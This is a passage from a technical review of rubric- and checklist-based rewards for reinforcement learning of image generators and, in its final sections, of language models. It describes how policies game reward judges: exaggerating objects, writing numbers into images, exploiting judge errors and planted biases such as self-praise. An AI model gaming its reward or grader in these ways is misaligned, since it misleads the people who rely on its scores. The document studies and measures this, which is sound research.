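| Ban and colleagues | About 18 for each prompt, ordered by dependency | 0 or 1, with an automatic 0 after a failed prerequisite | Plain mean, alongside a separate preference reward |
| *AutoRubric-T2I* | One set of rules for all prompts | Probability of "yes" | Weights learned from human choices |
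| Kan and colleagues | A new rubric for each comparison | 0 to 4 | Weights that the model assigns |
| *WeLM-Image* | A limited number for each prompt, from a prepared pool | A decision on each item, with the whole group in view | Weights by importance |

### Why separate criteria should resist gaming

A preference model can keep giving a picture slightly higher scores as it gets glossier. With a yes-or-no criterion, making the cups redder adds no reward once the judge accepts them as red, so the drift towards saturated colours that HPS produced should be weaker. But if the score is the probability of "yes", as in *AutoRubric-T2I*, moving from 0.97 to 0.99 still raises the reward, and in a group of similar pictures GRPO can turn that small gap into a full-size update.

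Yes-or-no answers cap the reward for each picture, but training raises the average reward over many pictures. As long as some pictures fail, the policy can still raise that average by drawing whatever passes most reliably. The rewards based on GenEval and on lettering are also capped for each picture, yet they led to flat drawings and enormous letters.

Developers can also use checklist results to correct training. *WeLM-Image* tracks the pass rate for each dimension separately, so persistent failures on rare requirements stay visible even when results on common ones improve, and developers can add training prompts for the weak dimensions. In RubricRL, a developer can change the reward by editing the list of aspects. The same correction to a preference model would usually require collecting new human choices and retraining it.

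The strongest practical argument for separate criteria is that they keep an image's beauty from hiding its other faults. *AutoRubric-T2I* gives the example of a prompt for only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, a newer preference model in the HPS series, the policy added a person, and the picture still scored highly. Under the separate rules, the same picture scored well on surface quality but poorly on details and structure.

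Finished systems also rank differently on popularity and faithfulness. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, recraft-v4 ranked 29th on Arena's public leaderboard but fourth of the 11 systems for faithfulness. Hunyuan-image-3.0 ranked higher on the leaderboard, at 15th, but only tenth for faithfulness. Developers therefore have good reason to measure the two separately.

A checklist limits how much visual quality can add to the reward, while a preference model has no such built-in limit. In RubricRL, three or four of the ten criteria assess visual quality, so together they can add at most 0.3 or 0.4.

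### What the average still allows

Even if the quality criteria can contribute at most 0.4 to the score, they can outweigh a missing object. Suppose one picture passes all six content criteria but only one of the four quality criteria, while another passes four content criteria and all four quality criteria. The first scores 0.7, and the second scores 0.8 despite being less faithful to the prompt. The mean is a sum with fixed weights, so all the earlier objections to such sums apply to it.

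When quality is left out of the list of criteria, it can still be traded against faithfulness elsewhere in the reward. Ban and colleagues add a preference score to the faithfulness score after subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A picture that is two standard deviations above average in preference and one below in faithfulness still gets a total of +1. This design sets no fixed limit on how much the preference score can contribute.

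One way to restrict the trade is to multiply. For image editing, where the model changes an existing picture according to an instruction, *WeLM-Image* combines scores for following the instruction (r_P), keeping the rest of the picture consistent (r_C) and visual quality (r_Q) as

r = r_P × (0.4 + 0.4 r_C + 0.2 r_Q)

If the model ignores the instruction completely, r_P is 0 and so is the reward, however good the picture looks. A high score on one criterion can still make up for a partial failure on another. A perfect-looking edit that follows half the instruction scores 0.5, and so does an edit that follows all of it with a consistency of 0.25 and a quality of 0. A similar formula for text-to-image training could use faithfulness as the multiplier, but errors in the faithfulness score would then distort the reward more.

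The larger problem is what the list leaves out. A longer list omits less, but its least important item also tends to matter less. By Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb, a list is safe only if all the unlisted faults together matter less than that item. If the item is the colour of a napkin, the unlisted faults will almost certainly matter more.

General quality criteria fill some of the gaps by combining many requirements into one criterion. In Feng and colleagues' sample list, a single criterion requires sharp focus, realistic lighting and shadows, natural textures and no rendering artifacts. This makes it a small composite score with only two possible values, so a picture that already fails because of a blurred background scores no lower on that criterion if it also shows a sixth finger.

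How a reward treats questions the judge cannot answer can create another loophole. *Arena-T2I Hard* counts these questions as failed, which can penalise a picture for an object that is reasonably out of sight. The editing reward in *WeLM-Image* imposes no penalty when the judge cannot assess a criterion. This is fairer to a single picture, but a policy could avoid penalties by hiding whatever it draws badly.

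Lists made only from the prompt miss unrequested additions. If every question is about whether something requested is present, an extra person in the background does not lower the score. Ban and colleagues therefore write a separate list of things that should be absent, but only where the user seems to want nothing extra. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 3,140 of their 10,000 prompts as strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background", and 2,405 as open, such as "cat in red moccasins". The open prompts get no questions about what should be absent. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

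Every strict prompt also gets a general question about whether the picture is free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt did not request. This can catch additions that nobody thought to list, but the judge has to assess the whole picture and decide what counts as prominent, which is much less precise than counting cups.

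## Do separate criteria hold up better? The direct comparisons

To compare rewards fairly, researchers need to train the same generator separately on each one, with the same prompts and settings, and then compare the results. Few studies do this, and most of those report benchmark scores for the finished models. A higher benchmark score does not show that a reward is harder to game. Showing that requires evidence from outside the reward, such as held-out scores that rise along with it or people who still prefer the images after long training.

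### Benchmark scores

Feng and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained each of four generators on seven rewards, changing only the reward between runs. Two of the generators are autoregressive and use the language models Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion). The other two, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, make pictures by removing noise. The team trained the first two with GRPO and the others with DiffusionNFT, which pulls the network towards its high-scoring pictures and away from its low-scoring ones without calculating the probability of each denoising step.

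Four of the rewards are single models: CLIP score, HPSv2, UnifiedReward and LLaVA-Reward, another preference model. Two are fixed-weight mixtures from earlier projects, AR-GRPO and X-Omni. The seventh is the ten-item rubric. GenEval gave these accuracies in percent:

| Reward | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.2 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| CLIP score | 80.9 | 56.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
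| HPSv2 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0 | 57.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-Reward | 76.4 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| AR-GRPO mixture | 80.0 | 55.9 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| X-Omni mixture | 80.8 | 55.7 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Rubric | 84.7 | 60.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

The rubric came first with all four generators on both benchmarks. It beat the next-best reward by 2.9 to 5.6 points on GenEval, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts. The instructions for choosing the rubric's criteria favour both benchmarks, so the small leads on DPG-Bench are probably a better guide to ordinary prompts than the large leads on GenEval.

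Training on CLIP score alone raised GenEval scores on all four generators, by 1.2 to 4.6 points, and DPG-Bench scores by 1.8 to 2.9 points. On three of the four, it beat both fixed-weight mixtures on GenEval. FLUX.1-dev even improved at counting (75.3% to 80.6%) and position (69.0% to 72.5%), which CLIP measures poorly. These results are good evidence against the claim that training on CLIP score always fails.

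The GenEval result doesn't show that the pictures stayed good, because GenEval only checks their content. The Flow-GRPO runs that ended in flat drawings on plain backgrounds also had high GenEval scores. Feng and colleagues compare finished models and don't plot the reward against held-out scores during training, so we can't tell from their tables whether CLIP score or the rubric had begun to diverge from image quality by the end.

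How well HPSv2 performs as a reward depends heavily on the benchmark. Training on it lowered GenEval on both noise-removing generators, by 4.7 points on Qwen-Image and 1.0 on FLUX.1-dev. The same two runs raised DPG-Bench, from 82.4 to 85.3 on Qwen-Image and from 64.0 to 66.7 on FLUX.1-dev. On DPG-Bench, HPSv2 was second only to the rubric on three of the four generators.

Identical settings can also favor some rewards over others. Rewards go wrong at different speeds, so training of a fixed length can end after one reward's best point and before another's. Separately, the LLaVA-Reward results for Qwen2.5 look doubtful because they match the untrained model's in every category of both benchmarks. Either that run changed nothing or someone copied the wrong row.

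The rubric did not improve every category. On the small Qwen2.5 generator, counting accuracy on GenEval went from 25.0% to 24.7%, while the AR-GRPO mixture raised it to 29.7%. The generator's score in DPG-Bench's "Other" category, which includes many counting cases, also fell from 84.3 to 68.0, though five of the other six rewards lowered it by 12 to 17 points too. Feng and colleagues blame the judge, o4-mini, which miscounts objects in poor pictures, such as tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. Another of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They made eight pictures per prompt with the untrained generator and kept the four that scored best on the rubric, and counting accuracy rose to 37.5%. So o4-mini could pick out better counts even among poor pictures, yet training on its answers did not improve the generator's counting. Perhaps o4-mini's errors became more common as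 the pictures changed during training, which would be a mild form of gaming. Or the training captions may have contained few numbers, so that the generator simply lacked practice.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports similar gains. A judge model uses one fixed rubric, distilled from examples of human choices, to pick the better of two pictures for a prompt. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this raised FLUX.1-dev from 66% to 80% on GenEval and from 83.8 to 85.8 on DPG-Bench. Weaker judges helped less, raising the GenEval score to 78% with GPT-5 and 74% with Qwen3-VL-8B.

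These runs provide little evidence on whether separate criteria beat a single score, because the paper compares them with the base model and with other generators, not with FLUX.1-dev trained on another reward. The obvious control would be to train with the same judge but without the rubric. The reward also isn't really a checklist, because, as Kan and colleagues point out, the judge makes one holistic decision after reading the criteria, so an image's beauty can still make up for a missing object.

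The paper argues that its method reduces gaming because the judge is frozen and applies the same rubric throughout training. But a policy can still exploit the errors a frozen scorer already has, even though freezing prevents retraining from adding new ones. HPSv2 and PickScore also stay frozen during training, and policies have gamed both.

The two papers also report different scores for FLUX.1-dev before training. Feng and colleagues report 81% on GenEval and 64 on DPG-Bench, while *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports 66% and 84. Feng and colleagues rewrite the GenEval prompts for at least some of their generators, which may explain part of the difference. Because the starting scores differ, a GenEval result of 80% in one paper and 90% in the other does not show which reward is better.

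### Scores outside the reward

The training experiments in *Arena-T2I Hard* come closer to measuring resistance to gaming, because they track scores that are not part of the reward. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. They used one reward at a time and measured PickScore, HPSv3 and the faithfulness checklist on 1,000 other prompts.

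Training on HPSv3 raised HPSv3 by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but improved neither PickScore nor HPSv3. Results for FLUX.1-dev were much the same over 1,250 steps. Training on PickScore lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, while training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

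A 2.5% fall in PickScore matters because the score moves within a narrow range. In the Stable Diffusion run that ended with distorted bodies and near-identical faces, full training on PickScore raised it by only about 7%. The checklist therefore did make the images look worse, at least as measured by PickScore.

Training FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Surprisingly, the checklist gain was larger than from training on the checklist alone. PickScore may keep objects clear enough for the judge to recognise, but with only one pair of runs, the difference could also be luck.

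These curves suggest that each reward prevents decline only in the qualities it measures. Training on HPSv3 harmed content more than training on the checklist harmed looks, but no curve shows checklist training improving a quality that the checklist does not measure. The rise in the checklist score does not prove that the pictures became more faithful, since training would also raise the score by finding pictures that the judge wrongly passes.

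### Win rates over the base model

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Gemini 3 Flash blindly compared images from trained models with images from the base model, judging looks and content together. It used the 1,000 held-out prompts and saw each pair in both orders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium won 52.2% of comparisons with its base model after training on PickScore, 32.9% after training on HPSv3, and 32.8% after training on ImageReward.

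A mixture of four rewards (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), weighted to balance their scales, gave 38.2%, which was worse than PickScore alone. The rewards did less harm on FLUX.1-dev, where PickScore gave 60.8%, HPSv3 50.7% and the four-way mixture 51.0%. The paper attributes the mixture's poor results to a bias towards looks that all four rewards share, which adding them together amplifies.

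PickScore combined with the checklist beat every one of these rewards on both generators. Its comparison with the four-way mixture changes both the rewards and the way they are added, because the researchers normalised PickScore and the checklist separately within each group before adding them, but used a plain weighted sum for the mixture. The method of adding probably explains little of the lead, since separate normalisation won only 51.3% of comparisons with the plain sum when they trained on PickScore and the checklist both ways.

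HPSv3 was a much worse reward than PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even though it predicts human choices more accurately. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that HPSv3 agrees with human choices on 76.9% of the pairs in test data from HPSv3's own family, compared with 65.6% for PickScore. On a second test set, the figures are 60.2% and 58.6%. Accuracy on ready-made pairs therefore proves little about how well a scorer will work as a reward in training. The same limit applies to the paper's finding that a rubric made vision-language judges 1.7 to 6.3 points more accurate.

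Ban and colleagues tested the same idea on stronger generators, and their comparison best separates the effects of the individual components. The table gives percentage win rates over the base model on about 1,000 prompts. The constraint checklist lists things that should be absent and applies only to prompts where extra content seems unwanted. All the Ideogram 4 runs also had a lettering reward.

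| Reward | FLUX.2, Gemini | FLUX.2, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score, in stages | 29.0 | 39.6 | – | – |
| Faithfulness checklist | 36.6 | 36.7 | – | – |
| PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| PickScore, faithfulness checklist | 57.7 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 45.1 |
| PickScore, both checklists | 58.1 | 61.1 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Arena's preference model | 50.7 | 41.7 | 26.6 | 28.5 |
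| Arena's model, faithfulness checklist | 58.9 | 55.7 | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| Arena's model, both checklists | 64.2 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 62.3 |

A reward made of separate, checkable questions can still make a generator worse. When the faithfulness checklist was used on its own, both judges preferred the base model almost two to one. The sample pictures show why, since the trained model washed out detail and dropped the requested style and scenery.

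Adding that same checklist to a preference model raised the win rate with both judges in all four pairs of runs, two on each generator. The gains range from 2 to 29 points and differ greatly between the judges, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single number in the table.

The case for the constraint checklist is weaker. On FLUX.2 with Arena's preference model, it added 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.4 with GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it added 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. (Ban and colleagues give the two Gemini gains as 7.1 and 4.9 points in their text, but their table shows 5.3 and 0.4.) With about 1,000 prompts, a difference of 0.4 is noise. The benefit is clearer on Ideogram 4 with Arena's preference model, where the checklist added 15 points under Gemini, enough for the trained model to beat the base model instead of losing to it.

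Most of this benefit may depend on long, detailed prompts. On 791 public prompts, which Ban and colleagues consider simpler, one set of FLUX.2 models won 52.7% of comparisons when trained with the preference model alone, 55.6% with the faithfulness checklist added, and 56.3% with both checklists added. These differences are about as large as the margin of error. Models trained with the checklist alone won only 33.6%.

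The fixed-weight mixture at the top of the table is harder to compare because its rewards change during training. It follows a published recipe with five stages of 30 steps each. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score are used throughout, while the second stage adds a GenEval reward and the fourth a lettering reward, each with its own prompts. These additions probably didn't cause the poor result. The reported figures come from whichever of five checkpoints, taken 30 steps apart, did best under Gemini. The first checkpoint should therefore fall at the end of the first stage, when only the three scores had been used, and its win rate can't have been above 29.0%. PickScore alone reached 46.1%, so HPSv2, CLIP score or the way the recipe combined them did real harm, though no run tested which was responsible.

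Comparing each reward at its best checkpoint also limits what the table can show about gaming, because a reward that peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one that held up to the end. Ban and colleagues do give a clue about what happened later. In an experiment on runs that combined checklists with extra detectors for known faults, they averaged each run's two best checkpoints, which came at steps 60 and 90 for both preference models. Even the rewards with the most safeguards therefore peaked well before step 150. The checklists raised the peak, but it isn't clear that they did much to prevent the decline.

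A better preference model still helps when the reward includes both checklists. The win rate was 53.7% with an Arena preference model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all the votes. Even the model trained on 10,000 votes did at least as well with the checklists as the full model did without them (50.7%). Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from adding a checklist than from collecting millions of votes.

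Each result in the table comes from one training run, and the published confidence intervals reflect only variation from the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs. The study is also not independent of *Arena-T2I Hard*, since the two share a lead author and several co-authors, and both come largely from Arena.

### Human votes

Feng and colleagues showed people pictures from models trained with different rewards and asked them to pick the best one for each of 100 prompts. People most often picked the picture from the model trained with the rubric. This is a fairly weak result because, with many models to choose from, the winner may have far less than half the votes and might not beat every rival in a one-to-one comparison.

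A second test by the same group is more relevant to gaming. The models trained on the rubric, on HPSv2 and on the AR-GRPO mixture each made two pictures per prompt. People chose the better one, and Feng and colleagues checked how often each reward matched their choice. The rubric matched most often and most consistently. This comes close to testing whether a reward still tracks human judgement on the pictures that training on it produces. But without the same test on the base model's pictures, we can't tell whether the match got worse during training, which would be direct evidence of gaming. The rubric may only have matched human judgement better from the beginning.

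*Arena-T2I Hard* reports a larger comparison, with 1,899 votes comparing the Stable Diffusion model trained on PickScore and the checklist with six others. Voters did not see Gemini's verdicts, and the pictures' left-right order was random. People preferred the PickScore-and-checklist model to the base model in 55.9% of votes, to the PickScore model in 56.2%, to the HPSv3 model in 63.0%, to the four-way mixture in 70.2% and to the ImageReward model in 95.5%. They also preferred it in 64.9% of votes to a model that had learned by repeatedly imitating its own best pictures, as selected by PickScore and the checklist, so the training method matters as well as the reward.

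The votes also give a rough idea of how each of the other rewards would have done against the base model. If every model has a fixed strength, as Elo ratings assume, then

odds(X beats base) = odds(X beats the combined model) / odds(base beats the combined model)

For PickScore, that is (43.8 / 56.2) / (44.1 / 55.9) = 0.99, or a win rate of about 50%. The human figures below come from this calculation, so they are estimates, not vote counts.

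| Reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Estimated human win rate over base | Gemini's win rate over base |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 43% | 32.9% |
| Four preference rewards together | 35% | 38.2% |
| ImageReward | 6% | 32.8% |

None of these four rewards seems to have produced pictures that people liked better than the base model's. The combined reward did, but with about 300 votes per opponent the margin of error is about 6 points, so its 55.9% against the base model is barely distinguishable from an even split. Its lead over the four-way mixture is much less likely to be due to chance, and is the best evidence from human votes that adding a checklist beats adding more preference models.

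For the newer generators, the votes come from Arena's public leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 ± 14 before training. Training with Arena's preference model and both checklists raised its score to 1190, and the final version, which averages the weights of two trained models, reached 1202 ± 13. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. If the margins are 95% intervals, FLUX.2 gained about 69 ± 19 points and Ideogram 4 gained about 20 ± 14. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons, a difference few users would notice.

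These scores show that real people prefer the trained models, but not that the checklists were responsible, because no model trained on a preference reward alone, a checklist alone or a fixed-weight mixture went on the leaderboard. Arena also took the training prompts from its own users, trained the preference model on their votes and reported the results on its own leaderboard. The voting is blind, so this is not a reason to doubt the scores themselves, but a model tuned to the tastes of Arena's voters may gain less elsewhere.

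### Why a rubric alone wins in one study and loses in another

Feng and colleagues got their best results from a rubric alone, but a checklist alone was among the worst rewards Ban and colleagues tried. The main reason is probably that three or four of Feng and colleagues' ten criteria are about visual quality, while Ban and colleagues' checklist covers only what the prompt asks for. The checklist therefore doesn't discourage a washed-out picture, and Ban and colleagues rely on the preference model to judge how the image looks.

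*Arena-T2I Hard* tests this explanation by replacing PickScore with a second checklist about visual quality and using the share of all questions passed as the only reward. The resulting model won 48.3% of comparisons with the model trained on PickScore and the content checklist, which is effectively a tie. A reward made entirely of separate criteria can therefore work about as well as one that includes a preference model, provided that some of the criteria concern quality. Training with the two checklists took roughly ten times as much computation, however, which is a practical reason to use the preference model.

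The researchers also rebuilt the reward from RubricRL, with about ten unordered criteria per prompt. The model trained on the two checklists beat the one trained on this reward in 54.0% of comparisons. They credit the dependencies between the checklist questions, and they may be right, since removing the dependencies from their own combined reward lowered performance by 4.2 points. But the two checklists contained about 29 questions per prompt, nearly three times as many as the rebuilt rubric, so the number of questions could explain some of the difference. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 general ones lowered performance by 3.4 points. These effects are all small compared with the harm done by HPSv3 or ImageReward.

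The studies also measure success differently. GenEval doesn't measure atmosphere or detail, so a generator that had lost both could still score very well. The judges in Ban and colleagues' study considered overall quality as well as faithfulness. If they had reported only GenEval scores, Ban and colleagues' checklist-only model might well have looked like a success. RubricRL's models might look less impressive in blind comparisons with their base models, though its quality criteria should offer some protection.

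The generators also differed in how capable they were before training. FLUX.2-dev was already strong, and Gemini expanded every test prompt before the model generated an image. A generator that already follows most instructions has less to gain from a content checklist and more to lose in appearance. The small Qwen2.5 model, which got barely half of GenEval right, had more to gain and less to lose. This is a guess, since no study has trained a weak and a strong generator on the same checklist and had people judge the results.

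The evidence favours a reward that scores content with a checklist and quality with either more criteria or a preference model. This is mainly because the resulting pictures did better in comparisons. There is much less evidence that such a reward stays reliable for longer.

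## How separate criteria are gamed

A checklist reward can keep rising after the pictures stop improving, for three reasons. The judge may pass items that a picture fails. The list may leave out something people care about, which can then get worse without lowering the reward. Or the policy may exaggerate an item far beyond what the prompt asks for, which spoils the picture while the judge still answers "yes" to every item. For image generators, most of the evidence consists of sample pictures. The controlled experiments were done on language models, where a judge grades written answers against a list of criteria.

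### Wrong answers from the judge

The clearest case in image generation predates checklist rewards. Black and colleagues had LLaVA, an early vision-language model, describe each picture, and rewarded the generator when the description resembled the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One picture that was supposed to show six turtles showed eight, below the words "sixx ttutttas". The lettering influenced the number LLaVA gave in its description, so the generator could raise its reward without drawing the right number of animals.

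The extra lettering also didn't lower the reward, which used BERTScore recall and so measured only how much of the prompt's content appeared in the description. Even if LLaVA had mentioned the strange words, the reward would have stayed much the same. A separate question such as "Are there exactly six turtles?" might not have helped, because LLaVA would have answered it from the same image, lettering included, but a question about unrequested text might have.

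A policy can game a judge's errors only if some kind of picture reliably gets an undeserved pass. In RubricRL, o4-mini sometimes counts too many objects and sometimes too few, for example when superfluous poles surround a traffic light. Errors in both directions add noise and slow learning. Feng and colleagues don't report which direction was more common, so the flat counting accuracy of their weakest generator is only weak evidence of gaming. On the larger Phi3 generator, training with the same judge raised counting accuracy from 45.6% to 61.3%. If o4-mini does count more accurately in better pictures, a checklist may be least helpful for weak generators, which have the most room to improve.

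A judge's average accuracy also depends heavily on the questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared its automatic verdicts with the majority answers of three annotators per question. They agreed on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. For 117 questions, the benchmark normally requires the judge to ground its answer in evidence from the picture. When the researchers skipped that step and asked the judge directly, as most checklist rewards do, it agreed with people on only 80, or 68.4%.

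Hard questions also matter more as training goes on. Once every picture in a group passes an item, that item no longer affects the advantages, so the update depends on the items that some pictures still fail. Suppose the judge is right 98% of the time on eight easy items and 70% of the time on two hard ones. Its average accuracy is about 92%, which sounds reassuring. But if the policy has mastered the eight easy items, most of the differences within a group come from answers that are right only 70% of the time. The judge has not changed, yet the training signal has become much less accurate. (The numbers are invented.)

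### GenEval and newer pictures

Narrow checks by an object detector can also become less informative as generators improve. *GenEval* (2023), for example, relies on a fixed detector. It reports that the detector-based verdicts matched those of human annotators on 83% of pictures, while pairs of annotators matched each other on 88%. On 860 pictures where five annotators agreed unanimously, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP score with a pass-or-fail cut-off.

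Those pictures came from generators released in 2023 or earlier. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a way of steering a generator while it makes a picture, argues that GenEval has since drifted from what it should measure. The detector failed 227 of EPIC's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the requirements. It overturned 29 of the 41 failures on colour prompts, as well as some on counting and position. Kamath and colleagues designed a successor, GenEval 2, in 2025 to deal with this drift.

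The audit is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The auditor, GPT-5.5, is itself a model, and it checked only pictures the detector had failed, so the audit can't show how often the detector passes bad ones. An unchanged detector would also produce a large share of false alarms among its failures once generators got good. Suppose a generator gets 980 of 1,000 pictures right, and the detector catches all 20 bad ones but wrongly fails 9% of the good ones. It then fails about 108 pictures, of which 88, or 81%, are fine. In 2023, when generators made many more real mistakes, false alarms would have been a much smaller share of the same detector's failures.

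In either case, a GenEval score near the top is weak evidence of faithfulness to the prompt. A policy that already draws the right objects can still raise the score by making them easier for the detector to recognise, which may partly explain why Flow-GRPO ended up with flat drawings on plain backgrounds. This is also a reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two between rewards that reach about 90%.

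### What the list leaves out

Even when the judge answers correctly, the policy's images can still be poor in ways the checklist does not cover. This is why the generator that Ban and colleagues trained on a faithfulness checklist alone produced washed-out pictures.

The same model also dropped requested styles and scenery, which is more surprising because the questions do cover style. One possible explanation is that each question carries little weight. The lists average 18 questions per prompt, so a single style question is worth about 0.055 of the reward, the same as a question about the colour of a minor object. If a plain rendering makes two or three objects easier to recognise, dropping the style can raise the total reward. This is a guess, because Ban and colleagues don't report results for each question. They could check it by comparing the pass rates for style and object questions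 during training.

### Criteria met too well

Another prompt from Ban and colleagues describes children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A model trained on a preference reward and the faithfulness checklist drew the steam but put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues think the checklist encourages extra objects that make the requested ideas easier to recognise.

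A yes-or-no answer caps the reward for any one picture, but an object that the judge might overlook is still a risk, and the dependencies between questions increase it. Suppose the list for this prompt has ten questions. One asks whether there are toys, and four more depend on it, including whether the toys consist only of steam. If the judge recognises the faint shapes in 70% of pictures, those pictures score 1.0 and the others score 0.5, for an average of 0.85. With a solid horse in every picture, the judge always sees a toy and fails only the question about steam, so every picture scores 0.9. The horse raises the average reward even though the list contains a question that penalises it and the judge answers that question correctly. (These numbers are invented too.)

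This is one picture, chosen to illustrate a point, and nobody has counted how often this happens. The preference reward may also have contributed, since optimizing for preference models tends to add decoration on its own. But the explanation also fits results from a detector reward, which produced bare scenes with the requested objects in the centre, another way of making them unmistakable. Whether the policy adds a second copy or clears the background probably depends on which gets a higher score from the particular scorer.

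A model can game questions about what should be absent by drawing less, because an empty picture satisfies them all. When Ban and colleagues applied such questions to every prompt, one picture lost its unwanted decoration but also its harmless background, which became plain white.

### Measuring exploitation in language models

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising checklist score is false, which sample pictures can't show. They studied written answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO, using weighted criteria specific to each question. One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria for evaluation only.

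Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed and had failed at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

For example, if the newly passed criteria have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 78 of that weight, the rate is 39%. Criteria that split the panel do not count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

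They trained the model with a weak judge and a strong one in each subject. The agreement figures below compare each judge with the panel's majority on answers the model gave before training.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
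| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the whole panel rejected. The reward from GPT-4o-mini was still rising, but the panel's score had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same course, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

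The change in the exploitation rate during training is more informative about gaming than its level. A criterion that flips from fail to pass is more likely than average to be borderline, so the judge's random errors will be over-represented among the new passes. The strong judge wrongly passed only about 5% of all medical criteria before training, yet its exploitation rate was at least 15% throughout. Some of this measured exploitation would probably appear even in a run without gaming. A rise from 39% to 65% is much harder to explain by random error.

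The judge's errors seem similar to those seen with images. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that wasn't in the answer, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related instead of what was required. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

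A judge scoring images against a checklist can make all of these errors. It might pass RubricRL's sample criterion, which combines focus, lighting, textures and the absence of artifacts, when an image meets only part of it. It might also assume that a cup stands on a table whose surface is out of view, or accept a mandolin as a guitar. Splitting compound criteria is an easy precaution, but it would address only the first kind of error, which is the largest of the three groups.

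The exploitation rate takes three calls to expensive models for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the criteria in view. The method then compares how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the criteria in its instructions:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, criteria)]

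with each logarithm averaged over the tokens in the answer. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy comes to write as if it could always see the list. In all four runs it closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's own score kept climbing and gave no reason to stop.

### Biases planted in the judge

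In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which errors a judge will make, or when the policy will find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding errors of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against the criteria and another looks only for a chosen feature:

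reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers planted a bias toward one of four features: certain words, a certain layout, phrases that bless the reader, or the model's praise for its own answer. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical-advice tasks, for a total of eight training runs of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six runs. It did not learn to use blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the layout in the medical tasks, possibly because such answers are rare there and training needs at least a few examples to reinforce.

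Across six runs, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. The best predictor of when it began was whether the feature already went with good answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in others and below 1 if it is less common. In the instruction-following tasks, the chosen words had an odds ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Training on the real task had presumably made the chosen words more common along with the good answers, so the policy began exploiting them sooner. Six runs is a small sample, but a higher odds ratio went with earlier exploitation within both sets of tasks.

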